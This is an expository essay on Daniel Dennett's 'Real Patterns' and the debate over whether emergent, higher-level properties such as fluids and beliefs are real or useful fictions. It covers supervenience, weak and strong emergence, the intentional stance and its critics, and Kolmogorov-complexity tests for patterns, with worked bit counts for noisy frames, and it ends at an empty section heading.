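# Dennett on emergent properties: real patterns or useful fictions

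## What it means for a higher-level property to be emergent, real or useful

*Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace 2024) compares two good descriptions that physicists have of a sealed box of water a few centimetres across. In the first, the box holds about 10²⁴ atoms or molecules, which push and pull on their near neighbours and move according to Newton's laws. A full description takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, three for the position and three for the velocity of each particle. In the second, the box holds a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary smoothly from place to place. A few smooth functions describe the fluid completely, and the Navier-Stokes equation, the standard equation of fluid flow, gives its behaviour from then on. The first description includes particles and empty space but no fluid, while the second includes a fluid but no particles, which raises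 the question of which is really there.

The same question comes up about cells, tornadoes and minds. Philosophers discuss it as a question about emergence, in which higher-level properties or behaviour arise from the interaction of simpler parts. In an influential answer, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that higher-level things are patterns, and that some patterns are real because they make the world easier to describe and predict. Dennett was much more concerned with beliefs than with water, but water is easier to think about, and most of the debate's vocabulary fits it.

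A higher-level property, such as pressure or the belief that it will rain, belongs to a whole system, and the terms for it do not apply to the system's smallest parts. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* gives the example of a cup of water, which is fluid and transparent although no single molecule in it could be either. Weight is different, because each molecule has weight and the cup's weight is the total. A fundamental property is one that no deeper level fixes, so physicists take it as given and use it to explain other things. Atoms only stand in for the fundamental level here. They consist of nuclei and electrons, which in turn arise from quantum fields, and physicists expect something deeper still. Anyone who says that only fundamental things really exist must therefore deny that atoms exist, as well as water.

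### No change above without a change below

The two descriptions of the box are not independent. If two boxes matched in the position and velocity of every particle, they would have to match in pressure and temperature too. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) defines it this way: one set of properties supervenes on another when no two things can differ in the first without differing in the second. The entry gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must share the original's colours and shapes, because these supervene on the microphysical details of the canvas. But it can have a different price, and it has a different painter.

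Lower-level details often determine a higher-level property without being determined by it. Countless arrangements of molecules give the same pressure, so the molecules can change arrangement while the pressure stays the same.

The strength of the "cannot" matters a good deal. Two perfect spheres cannot differ in surface area without differing in volume, and this would be true whatever the laws of nature were. Metals that differ in electrical conductivity also differ in how well they conduct heat, but this is a law of nature, and philosophers usually assume that the law could have been different. They call the first kind of necessity metaphysical and the second nomological.

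Supervenience does not settle whether the water in the box is real or there are only molecules, since people who hold either view can accept that the molecules fix the pressure. Nor does it settle whether the mind is physical. Nearly everyone agrees that the mental supervenes on the physical, including dualists, who hold that the mind is non-physical. They disagree about how strong the "cannot" is in the claim that the mental cannot differ without a physical difference.

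### Weak and strong emergence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes the general notion of emergence as a combination of dependence and autonomy. A tornado depends on the air and dust in it, but a meteorologist can understand tornadoes well without knowing any particle physics. Accounts of emergence differ mainly in how much autonomy they allow.

In weak emergence, the lower level determines the higher level, and one could in principle derive the higher level from the lower, though often only by working through every step. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, takes an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. A small cluster of cells called a glider travels across the grid. Few people who knew only the rule would expect gliders, yet they can be calculated from the rule and the starting layout.

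Philosophers disagree about what makes such a case emergent. Chalmers's first definition requires the higher-level facts to be unexpected, given the principles of the lower level. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, instead calls a large-scale state weakly emergent if one can derive it from the small-scale rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. His example is the R pentomino, a five-cell shape in the Game of Life that produces debris and gliders as it spreads. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows forever except to run the game and watch. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps, so human slowness is not the reason. A lone glider is a doubtful case by this stricter test, because it repeats itself every four steps and anyone who has seen one cycle can predict the rest.

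Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, are unhappy with both ideas. Surprise varies with the observer, and it is hard to tell an impossible derivation from one that nobody has found yet. They propose a condition on how states change over time. Let *a* be the exact state of all the molecules in the box. Let Φ be the averaging step that turns this into a fluid state, with a density, pressure and temperature at each place. Let E stand for the passing of a moment under the laws of one theory or the other. The fluid theory then emerges from the molecular one if

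Φ(E_molecules(*a*)) = E_fluid(Φ(*a*)).

Letting the molecules move and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then applying the fluid equations. The match may be approximate, and it may hold only under certain conditions, such as a large enough number of particles. This proposal seems the most useful of the three for the box of water, since it doesn't depend on anyone's expectations and covers cases where a shortcut exists.

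In strong emergence, the higher level has powers or laws that the lower level does not fix or account for. Chalmers defines it as the case where truths about the higher level do not follow from truths about the lower level even in principle, and he thinks consciousness is the only clear example. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not work out what it is like to see red, and that there seems to be no contradiction in a world physically identical to this one in which nobody is conscious. Chalmers still accepts that consciousness supervenes on the brain, but only as a matter of natural law, so the basic laws must include extra ones that link physical states to experiences.

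Like every proposed case of strong emergence, this one is disputed. Chalmers's second reason depends on the claim that any world someone can coherently conceive is possible, and philosophers disagree about that. Carroll and Parola object that quantum field theory predicts how the electrons in a brain will move, and that strong emergence would mean those predictions fail there. This objection has force against anyone who thinks consciousness moves matter, but less against Chalmers, who leaves open whether consciousness has any physical effects.

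The candidates outside the mind look weaker. Some philosophers of chemistry argue that the quantum facts about a molecule's parts do not fully determine its shape, while others reply that the first group overlooks the influence of the molecule's surroundings. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin wrote in 1992 that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for new fundamental powers at higher levels. Bedau found the idea "uncomfortably like magic", mainly because of the causal powers it involves.

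### Four attitudes to the water

Even if the water is at most weakly emergent and the molecules fix everything about it, people can take four quite different attitudes to it.

A realist holds that the water exists and that statements about its pressure and flow are literally true. The realist can also hold that the water is not fundamental, because it can depend on molecules and still exist.

An instrumentalist treats talk of the water as a tool for prediction that need not describe anything that exists. On this view, the flow equations are good if they correctly predict the gauge readings. Fine (1998) writes in *Fictionalism* that what matters about a theory for an instrumentalist is "its reliability in practice".

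Fictionalists go further and say that talk of the water, taken literally, is false, since the box holds only molecules, but they keep it as a useful pretence. Writing about beliefs in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*, Joyce compares the speaker to someone who can tell the story of Cinderella without believing in pumpkin coaches.

An eliminativist agrees that there is no water and concludes that people should stop talking as if there were. Joyce points out that this position combines a claim about what exists with a proposal about language, and that a fictionalist accepts the claim but rejects the proposal.

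All four positions predict the same readings from any gauge on the box, so no gauge could decide among them. This is one reason the debate can go on so long. Another is that writers use the labels inconsistently. For example, Wallace's instrumentalist about fluids says that there are really only atoms "arranged fluid-wise" and that it is convenient to pretend otherwise, which is fictionalism by the definitions above.

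### Dennett's position and the trouble with naming it

Dennett (1942–2024) was a professor of philosophy at Tufts University, where he co-directed the Center for Cognitive Studies. He wrote widely read books on consciousness, evolution and religion. According to the human origins research centre CARTA, he received the Erasmus Prize in 2012 for explaining science to the general public.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that beliefs and other higher-level things are patterns in what lower-level things do. On his account, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than an item-by-item listing, and people use such patterns to make predictions. A pattern can be real in this sense without being fundamental or matching any single object inside the system.

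Carroll and Parola apply the idea to emergence in general. Describing a box of molecules as a fluid discards almost all the information about it. Losing that much information about a system normally makes it impossible to predict. When prediction is still possible, that is a substantial fact about the molecules, and Carroll and Parola think the resulting structures deserve to be called real in Dennett's sense. A critic can accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a deflationary argument that words such as "cell", "cat" and "desire" pick out coarse-grained patterns in the physical facts and therefore add nothing to the list of what exists. Dennett and this critic could agree about every pattern and still disagree about whether being such a good pattern is enough to be real.

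Readers have classified Dennett's view in different ways. He had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, the points at which physicists treat an object's weight as acting. The philosophers Peter Smith and Fred Dretske both objected. Smith argued that centres of gravity are strictly speaking false simplifications, whereas Dennett wanted beliefs to be patterns that are really there. Dretske argued that centres of gravity are real. Dennett remarked that the two criticisms might cancel out, but he thought the comparison needed more support. He added an invented example, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. As an abstract point it has the same standing as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any use for it. Centres of gravity help physicists to represent real forces, and in that sense he was willing to call them real.

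Critics most often called Dennett an instrumentalist. *Instrumental Intentionality*, a critique that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, reads him as an instrumentalist about beliefs and desires and argues that his official theory conflicts with how he uses its key concepts. Dennett himself had accepted a version of the label in the 1980s, as Joyce notes, but he insisted that beliefs exist as abstract objects and that his instrumentalism was not fictionalist. Joyce therefore considers the common fictionalist reading of Dennett a mistake.

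By 1991 Dennett called his position "mild realism", the view that beliefs are as real as any pattern that reliably supports prediction. He placed it in the middle of five positions on whether beliefs are real. On the more realist side were Jerry Fodor, for whom beliefs are structures in the brain, and Donald Davidson, a closer ally. On the other side were Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder, and Paul Churchland, who denies that there are beliefs. At the end of his 1991 paper, Dennett asks whether his view is a sort of instrumentalism or a sort of realism. He says the view itself is "clearer than either of the labels" and leaves the question to anyone who still finds the labels illuminating.

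Dennett's refusal to choose between the two labels can be defended. On the definitions above, he agrees with the instrumentalist that predictive success is what justifies a posit, and with the realist that the thing posited exists. Whether those two claims are compatible depends on his argument, and calling him a realist or an instrumentalist would not settle it.

*Real Patterns* has become a standard text on emergence, although it is mainly about belief. Bedau and Humphreys (2008) reprinted it in *Emergence*, an anthology of readings from philosophy and science, as the last chapter of the philosophical part, directly after a chapter by Bedau on weak emergence. The paper opens with the question "Are there really beliefs?" and uses moving shapes and noisy rows of dots to help answer it.

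## 1971 to 1988: Belief as a tool of prediction, and the charge of instrumentalism

Dennett at first put aside the question of whether beliefs really exist. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), twenty years before *Real Patterns*, he asked only when ascribing beliefs and desires to something helps predict what it will do. His main example was a chess-playing computer.

### One chess computer, three stances

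A player who wants to predict the computer's next move could start from the machine's exact physical state and apply the laws of nature, tracing the effects of the input energy through the circuits until a piece of type strikes the paper and prints the reply. Dennett called this the physical stance. It should always work in principle, and it assumes nothing about what the machine is for, but it involves too many variables for any person to calculate. People mostly take the physical stance towards a computer when something has obviously gone wrong, for example when it has flood water in it.

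A player who knew the program could instead predict the computer's moves by following the instructions by hand. This is the design stance, which considers what each part does and ignores what it is made of. It works at several levels of detail, from single transistors up to large units that generate strategies and test their consequences. It saves an enormous amount of work, but it assumes that every part does its job. If a component failed, the prediction would be wrong, and nothing in the program would show the failure. Dennett added that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

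The remaining option is to work out the best move, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the computer's information about the board, and to expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance. It takes by far the least work, since the player needs to know nothing about the wiring or the program. It is also the riskiest, because it assumes that the machine is working properly and that its design is good. The prediction can fail because the program has a blind spot, because no single move is best, or because the player is not good enough at chess to find the best move. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious" and thought it a credit to the programmers that they came true often enough to be useful.

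The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving it, and the physical stance when repairing it.

Dennett used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can sometimes predict from the intentional stance. His definition did not require that such systems "really have beliefs and desires", and he thought doubts about whether they do were misplaced, because someone playing chess against a computer makes the same prediction whether he speaks of its beliefs or of its stored information. Dennett also wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. These two remarks gave good grounds to the critics who later called him an instrumentalist.

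Dennett also acknowledged how little the stance explains. If someone asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. That prediction is safe, but it would be just as safe for Martians who could hold a conversation, so it doesn't explain how human minds work. A theorist who describes an event in the brain as a message tacitly assumes that something in the brain understands messages. Dennett compared this assumption to a loan, which the theorist must repay by finding a mechanism that does the same job without understanding anything.

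### From the lectern to the thermostat

Ten years later Dennett had dropped his caution about "really". *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) held that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He now spelled out the strategy. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and which desires it ought to have, and then expects it to pursue those desires in the light of its beliefs. As a rule of thumb, the predictor assumes that the system believes every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie.

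The definition looks far too generous, a problem Dennett raised himself with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. One could correctly predict that the lectern will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Dennett answered that nobody gains anything by this, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional strategy is often the only practical way to get a prediction.

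A thermostat lies somewhere between the lectern and the chess computer. Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, for instance that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but he then took some of this back. With a different sensor and a different output, the same device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it concerns heat or boilers in particular. Strictly, it can believe only that something or other is too F or too G.

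Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear for complaints, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition gives its internal states more to do and leaves fewer other jobs that the device could perform unchanged. Eventually nobody can think of another setting in which it would work, and at that point Dennett was happy to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He saw no "magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a human being, only very large differences of degree. The example also defends his definition of belief against the worry that predictability is superficial, because a system that is predictable in this way over a wide range of situations needs a complicated interior.

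Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher broadly on Dennett's side, wanted a sharper line between things that have beliefs and things that don't. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* he points out that an animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and that no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food therefore unites facts that physiology leaves separate. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism covers every case in which the switch closes, so talk of belief unites nothing. Dennett's test for the lectern was whether a prediction told the observer anything new, which depends on how much the observer already knows. Bennett's test has the advantage of not depending on the observer's knowledge.

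### What the Martians miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection based on the observer's knowledge. Suppose Martians arrive who are so clever that people are to them what thermostats are to engineers. They see brokers and sell orders as clouds of particles, and they can predict days in advance which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average on the paper tape, without ever treating anyone as having beliefs. If belief is only a shortcut for less intelligent observers, then people are believers for one another but not for the Martians, and whether someone has beliefs depends on the observer's convenience.

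Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. In his example, a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians predict the exact motions of his fingers and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But countless other motions, by this broker or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who do not see this have failed to see "a real pattern", a phrase Dennett used as a title ten years later.

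Dennett added a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She asks the caller whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating many things, including how the car will brake to avoid a collision at a junction five miles away. The human's success without these calculations would look like magic to the Martian.

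Dennett pointed out a flaw in the story. A Martian who enters a contest with a human is already treating that human as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. Dennett concluded that any creatures that observe, predict and communicate must take the intentional stance towards themselves and one another, so the Martians would have the concept of the pattern even if they overlooked it in people.

Dennett's reply allows that the Martians could find the pattern. With enough extra calculation, they could work out that the other finger motions would have had the same result. The reply requires only that the pattern is there to be found and that even a complete list of particle positions does not include it. Dennett seems to be right about those two points, but the story gives no reason to change sides to a critic who accepts every pattern and still denies that patterns are real.

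Dennett's realism was mild even here. He thought that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Two rival interpretations may predict someone's behaviour about equally well, but in his view it is an objective fact that they do. Similarly, people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works doesn't depend on their choice.

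### Why does the strategy work?

Critics found this combination hard to accept. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, asked how belief can be perfectly objective if one can confirm it only from an interpreter's standpoint. The two claims are compatible if the interpreter's standpoint is a way of detecting something, as a photographic plate detects light. Dennett clearly meant it that way, but he then needed to explain what the interpreter detects.

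Engel also raised a problem that instrumentalists about science face. If a theory is not true, its successful predictions are puzzling. Likewise, if people do not literally have beliefs, it is puzzling that ascribing beliefs to them works so well. Many critics felt that instrumentalism got the order of explanation backwards, since electrons explain things because they exist, not the other way round.

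Dennett considered two answers to why the strategy works. One was that evolution has designed people to believe and want roughly what they ought to, which he admitted was true but uninformative. The informative answer would describe the machinery that evolution produced, and about that he wrote, "We just do not know."

Jerry Fodor, the philosopher at the most realist end of Dennett's scale, proposed a mechanism for belief. On his language of thought hypothesis, each belief corresponds to a brain state that has parts, much as a sentence has words, and when a person draws a conclusion, physical processes carry out the corresponding steps of reasoning. Ordinary talk about beliefs would then succeed because it describes what happens in the head.

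Dennett expected some loose version of this hypothesis to prove correct, but he objected to people who thought it had to be correct. In his view, they treated two empirical claims as one. The first, which he considered beyond doubt, is that human behaviour shows the pattern the intentional stance describes. The second is that a similar pattern in the brain produces the behavioural one. The best argument he could find for the second claim was that a finite brain copes with endless new situations, so it must use some compact and extendable system of representation, and human language is the only known model of one. But he noted that every version of the hypothesis so far required impossibly large amounts of computation. Separating the claims seems to be his best reply to the demand for an explanation, because one can know that a regularity exists before knowing what causes it, although the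 reply doesn't supply the explanation.

Fodor also questioned the emphasis on prediction. In 1991 Dennett recalled his reply, which was that people are often unpredictable, as chess opponents are, but only against a background of predictability. In chess the intentional stance usually rules out about ninety per cent of the legal moves, and the few that remain make the game interesting.

### Bad arithmetic and organic puppets

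In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) attacked both the assumption of rationality and the indifference to what happens inside the head. An ideally rational agent has no contradictory beliefs and draws every conclusion that follows from the beliefs it has. Everyday explanations take for granted that people are not like that. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that he values quarters at 23 cents or wants to cheat him. If "belief" meant the belief of an ideal agent, this explanation would make no sense, and neither would the psychological research on how people reason badly.

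Natural selection favours useful beliefs over true ones, so it does not guarantee that an animal's beliefs are true. An animal that falls ill once after eating something and then avoids every similar food may acquire many false beliefs but be much safer.

Stich saw that Dennett could respond by allowing for imperfect agents and finding which kind of imperfection best predicts a given person. Dennett had considered this but was uneasy about it, comparing a theory of belief that officially allows for error to a rule that a chess game is legal as long as it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves. Stich thought it simpler to drop the ideal of a perfect agent. On his account, people measure others against themselves. To say that someone believes it is raining is to say that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to say "It is raining." People can therefore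 say what someone believes despite familiar mistakes, and have difficulty only when the mistakes are very strange.

This objection damages the 1971 version of the view more than the 1981 version. If success in prediction is the test, a strategy that lets us predict small boys' bad arithmetic does better than one that does not. In *True Believers*, Dennett says that one starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards. But then "what it would be rational to do" no longer settles what to predict.

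Stich's other objection, which is harder to answer, concerns two robots Dennett had described, Ruth and Sally, that both act just like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally's program reaches the same results by a different route. The two robots are equivalent from the intentional stance, and Dennett welcomed this because he wanted human beings to count as believers, and so as responsible agents, whatever brain scientists might discover.

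Yet Dennett allowed an exception for startling discoveries, such as that some "people" are organic puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich asked why that should matter, since the puppets' behaviour would be as predictable as ever and so, by Dennett's definition, they would still be believers. If they were not believers, then what goes on inside would matter after all. Dennett's point about the improved thermostat only partly answers this objection. It shows that versatile behaviour requires complicated machinery somewhere, but the puppets' machinery could be on Mars.

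Lynne Rudder Baker criticized Dennett's view on different grounds in *Instrumental Intentionality*, which came out of her 1988 book *Saving Belief*. Many physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, think that either beliefs are scientifically respectable or all statements ascribing them are false. Dennett seemed to offer a third possibility, but Baker argued that he could not sustain it and that physicalists still had to choose between the other two.

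### What kind of thing a belief would be

Dennett himself explained the third possibility with a distinction from Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Illata are concrete things that scientists posit to explain what they observe, such as electrons. Abstracta are "calculation-bound entities or logical constructs", in Dennett's words as quoted by Stich. Dennett classed beliefs as abstracta.

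Dennett supported this with an example. Jacques shoots Pierre in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square. But their experiences and interests differ so much that they seem unlikely to share a single internal state, and none of them need have thought of that sentence. Stich accepted these facts but drew a weaker conclusion, that the four men need only be in states similar enough for the purposes of the conversation. He also complained that Dennett's position shifted, since the same paper says that the ordinary notion of belief lies midway between illata and abstracta.

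Centres of gravity were Dennett's standard example of abstracta. A centre of gravity has a position but no mass or colour, and a ring's lies in the empty space in the middle. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) called a centre of gravity "a theorist's fiction", though one with a well-defined role in physics. Understandably, some readers took him for a fictionalist because of such phrases.

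In "Instrumentalism Reconsidered", a short piece in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett tried to correct the impression that he was an instrumentalist. He declined to defend any "ism" of his own and said he would take the same position on beliefs that serious realists take on centres of gravity. This reply assumes that serious realists agree about centres of gravity.

Peter Smith and Fred Dretske raised opposite objections to Dennett's comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity. Smith pointed out that calculations of the pull between the Earth and the Moon often treat each body as a point where all its mass is concentrated. This is false, however good an approximation it may be, and Dennett wanted more than a good approximation for beliefs. Dretske started from the same physics, but described it in a way that is literally true: the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, and the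 sum of those forces acts through a point. This seems the better description of what physicists are committed to, and it suits Dennett's purpose because it makes centres of gravity both useful and respectable.

Some well-defined points deserve less respect than others. Dennett's example was the centre of population of the United States, where a line with as many inhabitants to the north as to the south crosses a line with as many to the east as to the west. He made the definition absurdly precise, excluding astronauts in orbit and locating each inhabitant by the navel. The point exists if centres of gravity do, and it moves whenever people take trains. But Dennett doubted that it had any value in science. Like the centre of his lost socks, it differs from a centre of gravity only in usefulness.

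Engel thought that this left the main issue open. Calling a concept "useful" could mean that it yields successful predictions, which an instrumentalist would accept, or that it fits something independent of the people who use it, which a realist wants. The concept of a centre of gravity has forces to fit. For beliefs, Dennett had so far pointed to a pattern in behaviour without saying what makes something a pattern. In 1991 he proposed testing whether a candidate pattern shortens the description of the data.

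## 1991: A pattern is real if it shortens the description of the data

The second part of *Real Patterns* concerns six black-and-white pictures, which Dennett called frames and labelled A to F. Each frame has 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. The same program made all six. Along each row it prints ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so a clean frame would show five black squares with white gaps. Dennett named this pattern "bar code". The program also gives some dots the wrong colour, more often in some frames than in others. In D the bars are almost perfect. A and C have 25 per cent noise, but the bars still show. F looks like random speckle, and readers have to take Dennett's word that the same program produced it.

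Someone who knows how Dennett made the six frames may want to say that they all contain bar code and that it is merely hidden in F. Dennett resisted this because an indiscernible pattern sounds as contradictory as a silent symphony, and he took the contradiction seriously. He held that a pattern is by definition something a perceiver might recognise. But he didn't want the answer to depend on anyone's eyesight, so he needed a test of whether a pattern is discernible in principle. He based the test on the task of sending a frame from one place to another.

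The crudest way to send a frame is the bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. It works for any picture, even one with no pattern. For frame D, a message such as "ten rows of ninety, ten black followed by ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 …" takes far fewer bits in a suitable code. Dennett holds that any description more efficient than the bit map describes a real pattern in the data, and that a pattern is real if such a description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

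### Randomness as incompressibility

The criterion rests on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series of digits is random if the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the series itself. The length of that program is the series' algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity. Chaitin, Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov introduced the idea independently in the 1960s, according to *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008).

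In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez compare two lists of a million binary digits. One records a million tosses of a fair coin, and no description of it is substantially shorter than listing every digit. The other repeats 01, so the instruction to print "01" half a million times describes it completely. Dennett adopted Chaitin's definition of randomness and added its converse, that a series has a pattern if and only if it is not random.

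Whether a series contains a pattern by Dennett's criterion doesn't depend on how it looks. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants, and only the part that specifies how many to print gets longer. A million digits of π therefore contain a pattern, even if a reader can't see it.

Patterns in this sense are rare. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of 900 dots, but fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ messages shorter than 890 bits, and each message can stand for only one frame. So whatever code the sender uses, it can shorten fewer than one frame in a thousand by more than ten bits. By the same argument, it can shorten fewer than one in 10³⁰ by more than a hundred bits, so a frame filled in by coin tosses would practically never allow a saving that large.

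### What the noise costs

Dennett remarked that noisier frames need longer descriptions but gave no bit counts for the noisy frames, though we can calculate them. Suppose 10 per cent noise means that each dot independently has a one-in-ten chance of being the wrong colour. The sender first describes the clean bars and then has to specify which dots are wrong.

The simplest way to specify the wrong dots is to list their addresses. Each address takes ten bits, because nine bits can distinguish only 512 dots and ten can distinguish 1,024. At 1 per cent noise, the list has about nine addresses and takes 90 bits. At 10 per cent it takes 900 bits, as many as the bit map, and at 25 per cent it takes 2,250. If this were the only available code, the bars in frames A and C would not be real, although anyone can see them.

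The list wastes about 18 of its 90 bits on the order of the nine addresses, since the receiver would end up with the same frame from any of the 362,880 possible orders. A better method is for both sides to agree beforehand on a numbered catalogue of all the frames that differ from the clean bars in exactly nine dots. The sender then transmits the number nine, to identify the catalogue, followed by the frame's place in it. The catalogue has about 2⁷⁰ entries, so sending the frame's place takes about 70 bits.

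In general, the cost of the errors with an efficient code is about 900 × H(p) bits. Here p is the noise rate and H(p) is its binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the average number of bits per dot needed to tell the receiver whether the dot is right or wrong. At 1 per cent noise it is only 0.08, because the receiver can expect nearly every dot to be right. At 50 per cent it is a full bit. Grünwald and Vitányi state the general result that the shortest description of a long series of independent tosses of a biased coin is the length of the series times H(p), plus or minus an amount that becomes negligible relative to the length as the series grows.

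| Noise rate | Wrong dots, on average | Bits to list their addresses | Bits with an efficient code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 40% | 360 | 3,600 | 874 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

Both columns leave out the description of the bars, which adds the same small amount at every noise rate. If that description takes 50 bits, a frame with 25 per cent noise takes about 780 bits in total, 120 fewer than the bit map, so the bars pass the test. At 50 per cent noise, each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so knowing about the bars doesn't help the receiver. The message is slightly longer than the bit map, as Dennett observed of frame F.

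The difference between the last two columns explains Dennett's phrase about what anyone can concoct. Someone who knew only the address method would conclude that the bars disappear at 10 per cent noise. Someone with the catalogue method would correctly disagree, because it gives a description that saves about 428 bits, even after using 50 on the bars. That description exists whether or not the first person has thought of it, so whether the bars are still there depends on the best possible code.

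At 40 per cent noise, the efficient code saves 26 bits, fewer than the 50 needed to describe the bars, so the pattern doesn't shorten the description of a 900-dot frame. In a frame ten times as large, the code would save about 261 bits and the bars would take hardly any more bits to describe, so the same pattern with the same noise would shorten the description. A faint pattern can therefore be real in a large body of data but not in a small sample of it, because the sample may contain too little evidence of the pattern. This fits Dennett's description of a frame as a window on an indefinitely larger world of data.

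### Why naming a frame does not compress it

The criterion seems easy to cheat. Dennett had already named his frames, so the sender could transmit the letter F, which is far shorter than 900 bits.

Dennett replied in a footnote that a description has to belong to a general system that could describe any frame. Three bits are enough to pick out one of six frames, but only for a receiver who already has all six. A general system needs a name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, and the longest of those names will take as many bits as the bit map. Dennett added that proper names are the least efficient way to express a generalisation, as in "Alf is tall and Bill is tall and …", which saves nothing however long the list gets.

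Someone could also cheat by designing a programming language in which the single letter F prints frame F. Grünwald and Vitányi address such cases by proving that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. A program in one general-purpose language can always begin with a translator for another, so the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data in the two languages differ by at most the length of a translator, which stays the same however long the data are.

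This answer is better for long series than for short ones. A translator may well take more than 900 bits, and then the theorem does not rule out the cheat for a single frame. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that the theory makes meaningful statements about series of increasing length, and that an exact figure for one string means little. Suñé and Martínez discuss the same worry and agree with the philosopher Petersen that the bias becomes negligible if the language runs on a small enough basic machine. Dennett's picture of a frame as a window also helps, because an instruction to print frame F is no use for predicting the dots beyond the frame's edge, whereas someone who knows the bar code in frame A can go on guessing correctly three times out of four.

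### Why nobody can prove that a pattern is absent

Whether a pattern is real depends on the best possible code for the data, but no general method can find that code. Suppose that a program could measure the complexity of any series, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. Another program could then go through all possible series in order, measure each one, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That second program would need only a few thousand bits, yet it would print a series that no program of under a million bits can print. This contradiction shows that the measuring program cannot exist.

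A computer can approach the answer from above by trying more and more short programs and keeping the shortest one so far that prints the series, so its estimate never rises. But this is extremely slow. Grünwald and Vitányi quote Barron and Cover's summary, "You know, but you do not know you know," because in general there is no way to tell whether the current estimate is already a good one.

A single description shorter than the bit map is therefore enough to prove that there is a pattern, but failing to find such a description, however long the search, does not prove that there is none. Chaitin also proved that, for any fixed set of axioms, there is a limit to how complex a particular series can be proved to be. Most long series are random, but almost none of them can be proved random.

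Frame F is a good illustration because it isn't random. Dennett noted that his "random" dots came from a pseudo-random number generator, a small routine that anyone with a copy could run to get exactly the same digits. The generator, its starting value and the program that draws the bars together describe F. For 900 dots this description may be longer than the bit map, but for a big enough frame from the same program it would be much shorter. Since it would have to include the instruction for drawing the bars, anyone who says that bar code is present in all six frames has a better case than Dennett allowed. The figures in the table are correct for truly random noise, but for Dennett's own noise they show how much a sender would have to transmit without having worked out the generator.

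In practice, people use ordinary compression software as a stand-in for the ideal code. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse did this with six images of a checkerboard, each noisier than the one before. Each was 65 kilobytes as a bit map. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* gives their compressed sizes as 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes, which shows that being patterned is a matter of degree. This software could not shorten the last image, but another method might.

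### Seeing patterns and ignoring noise

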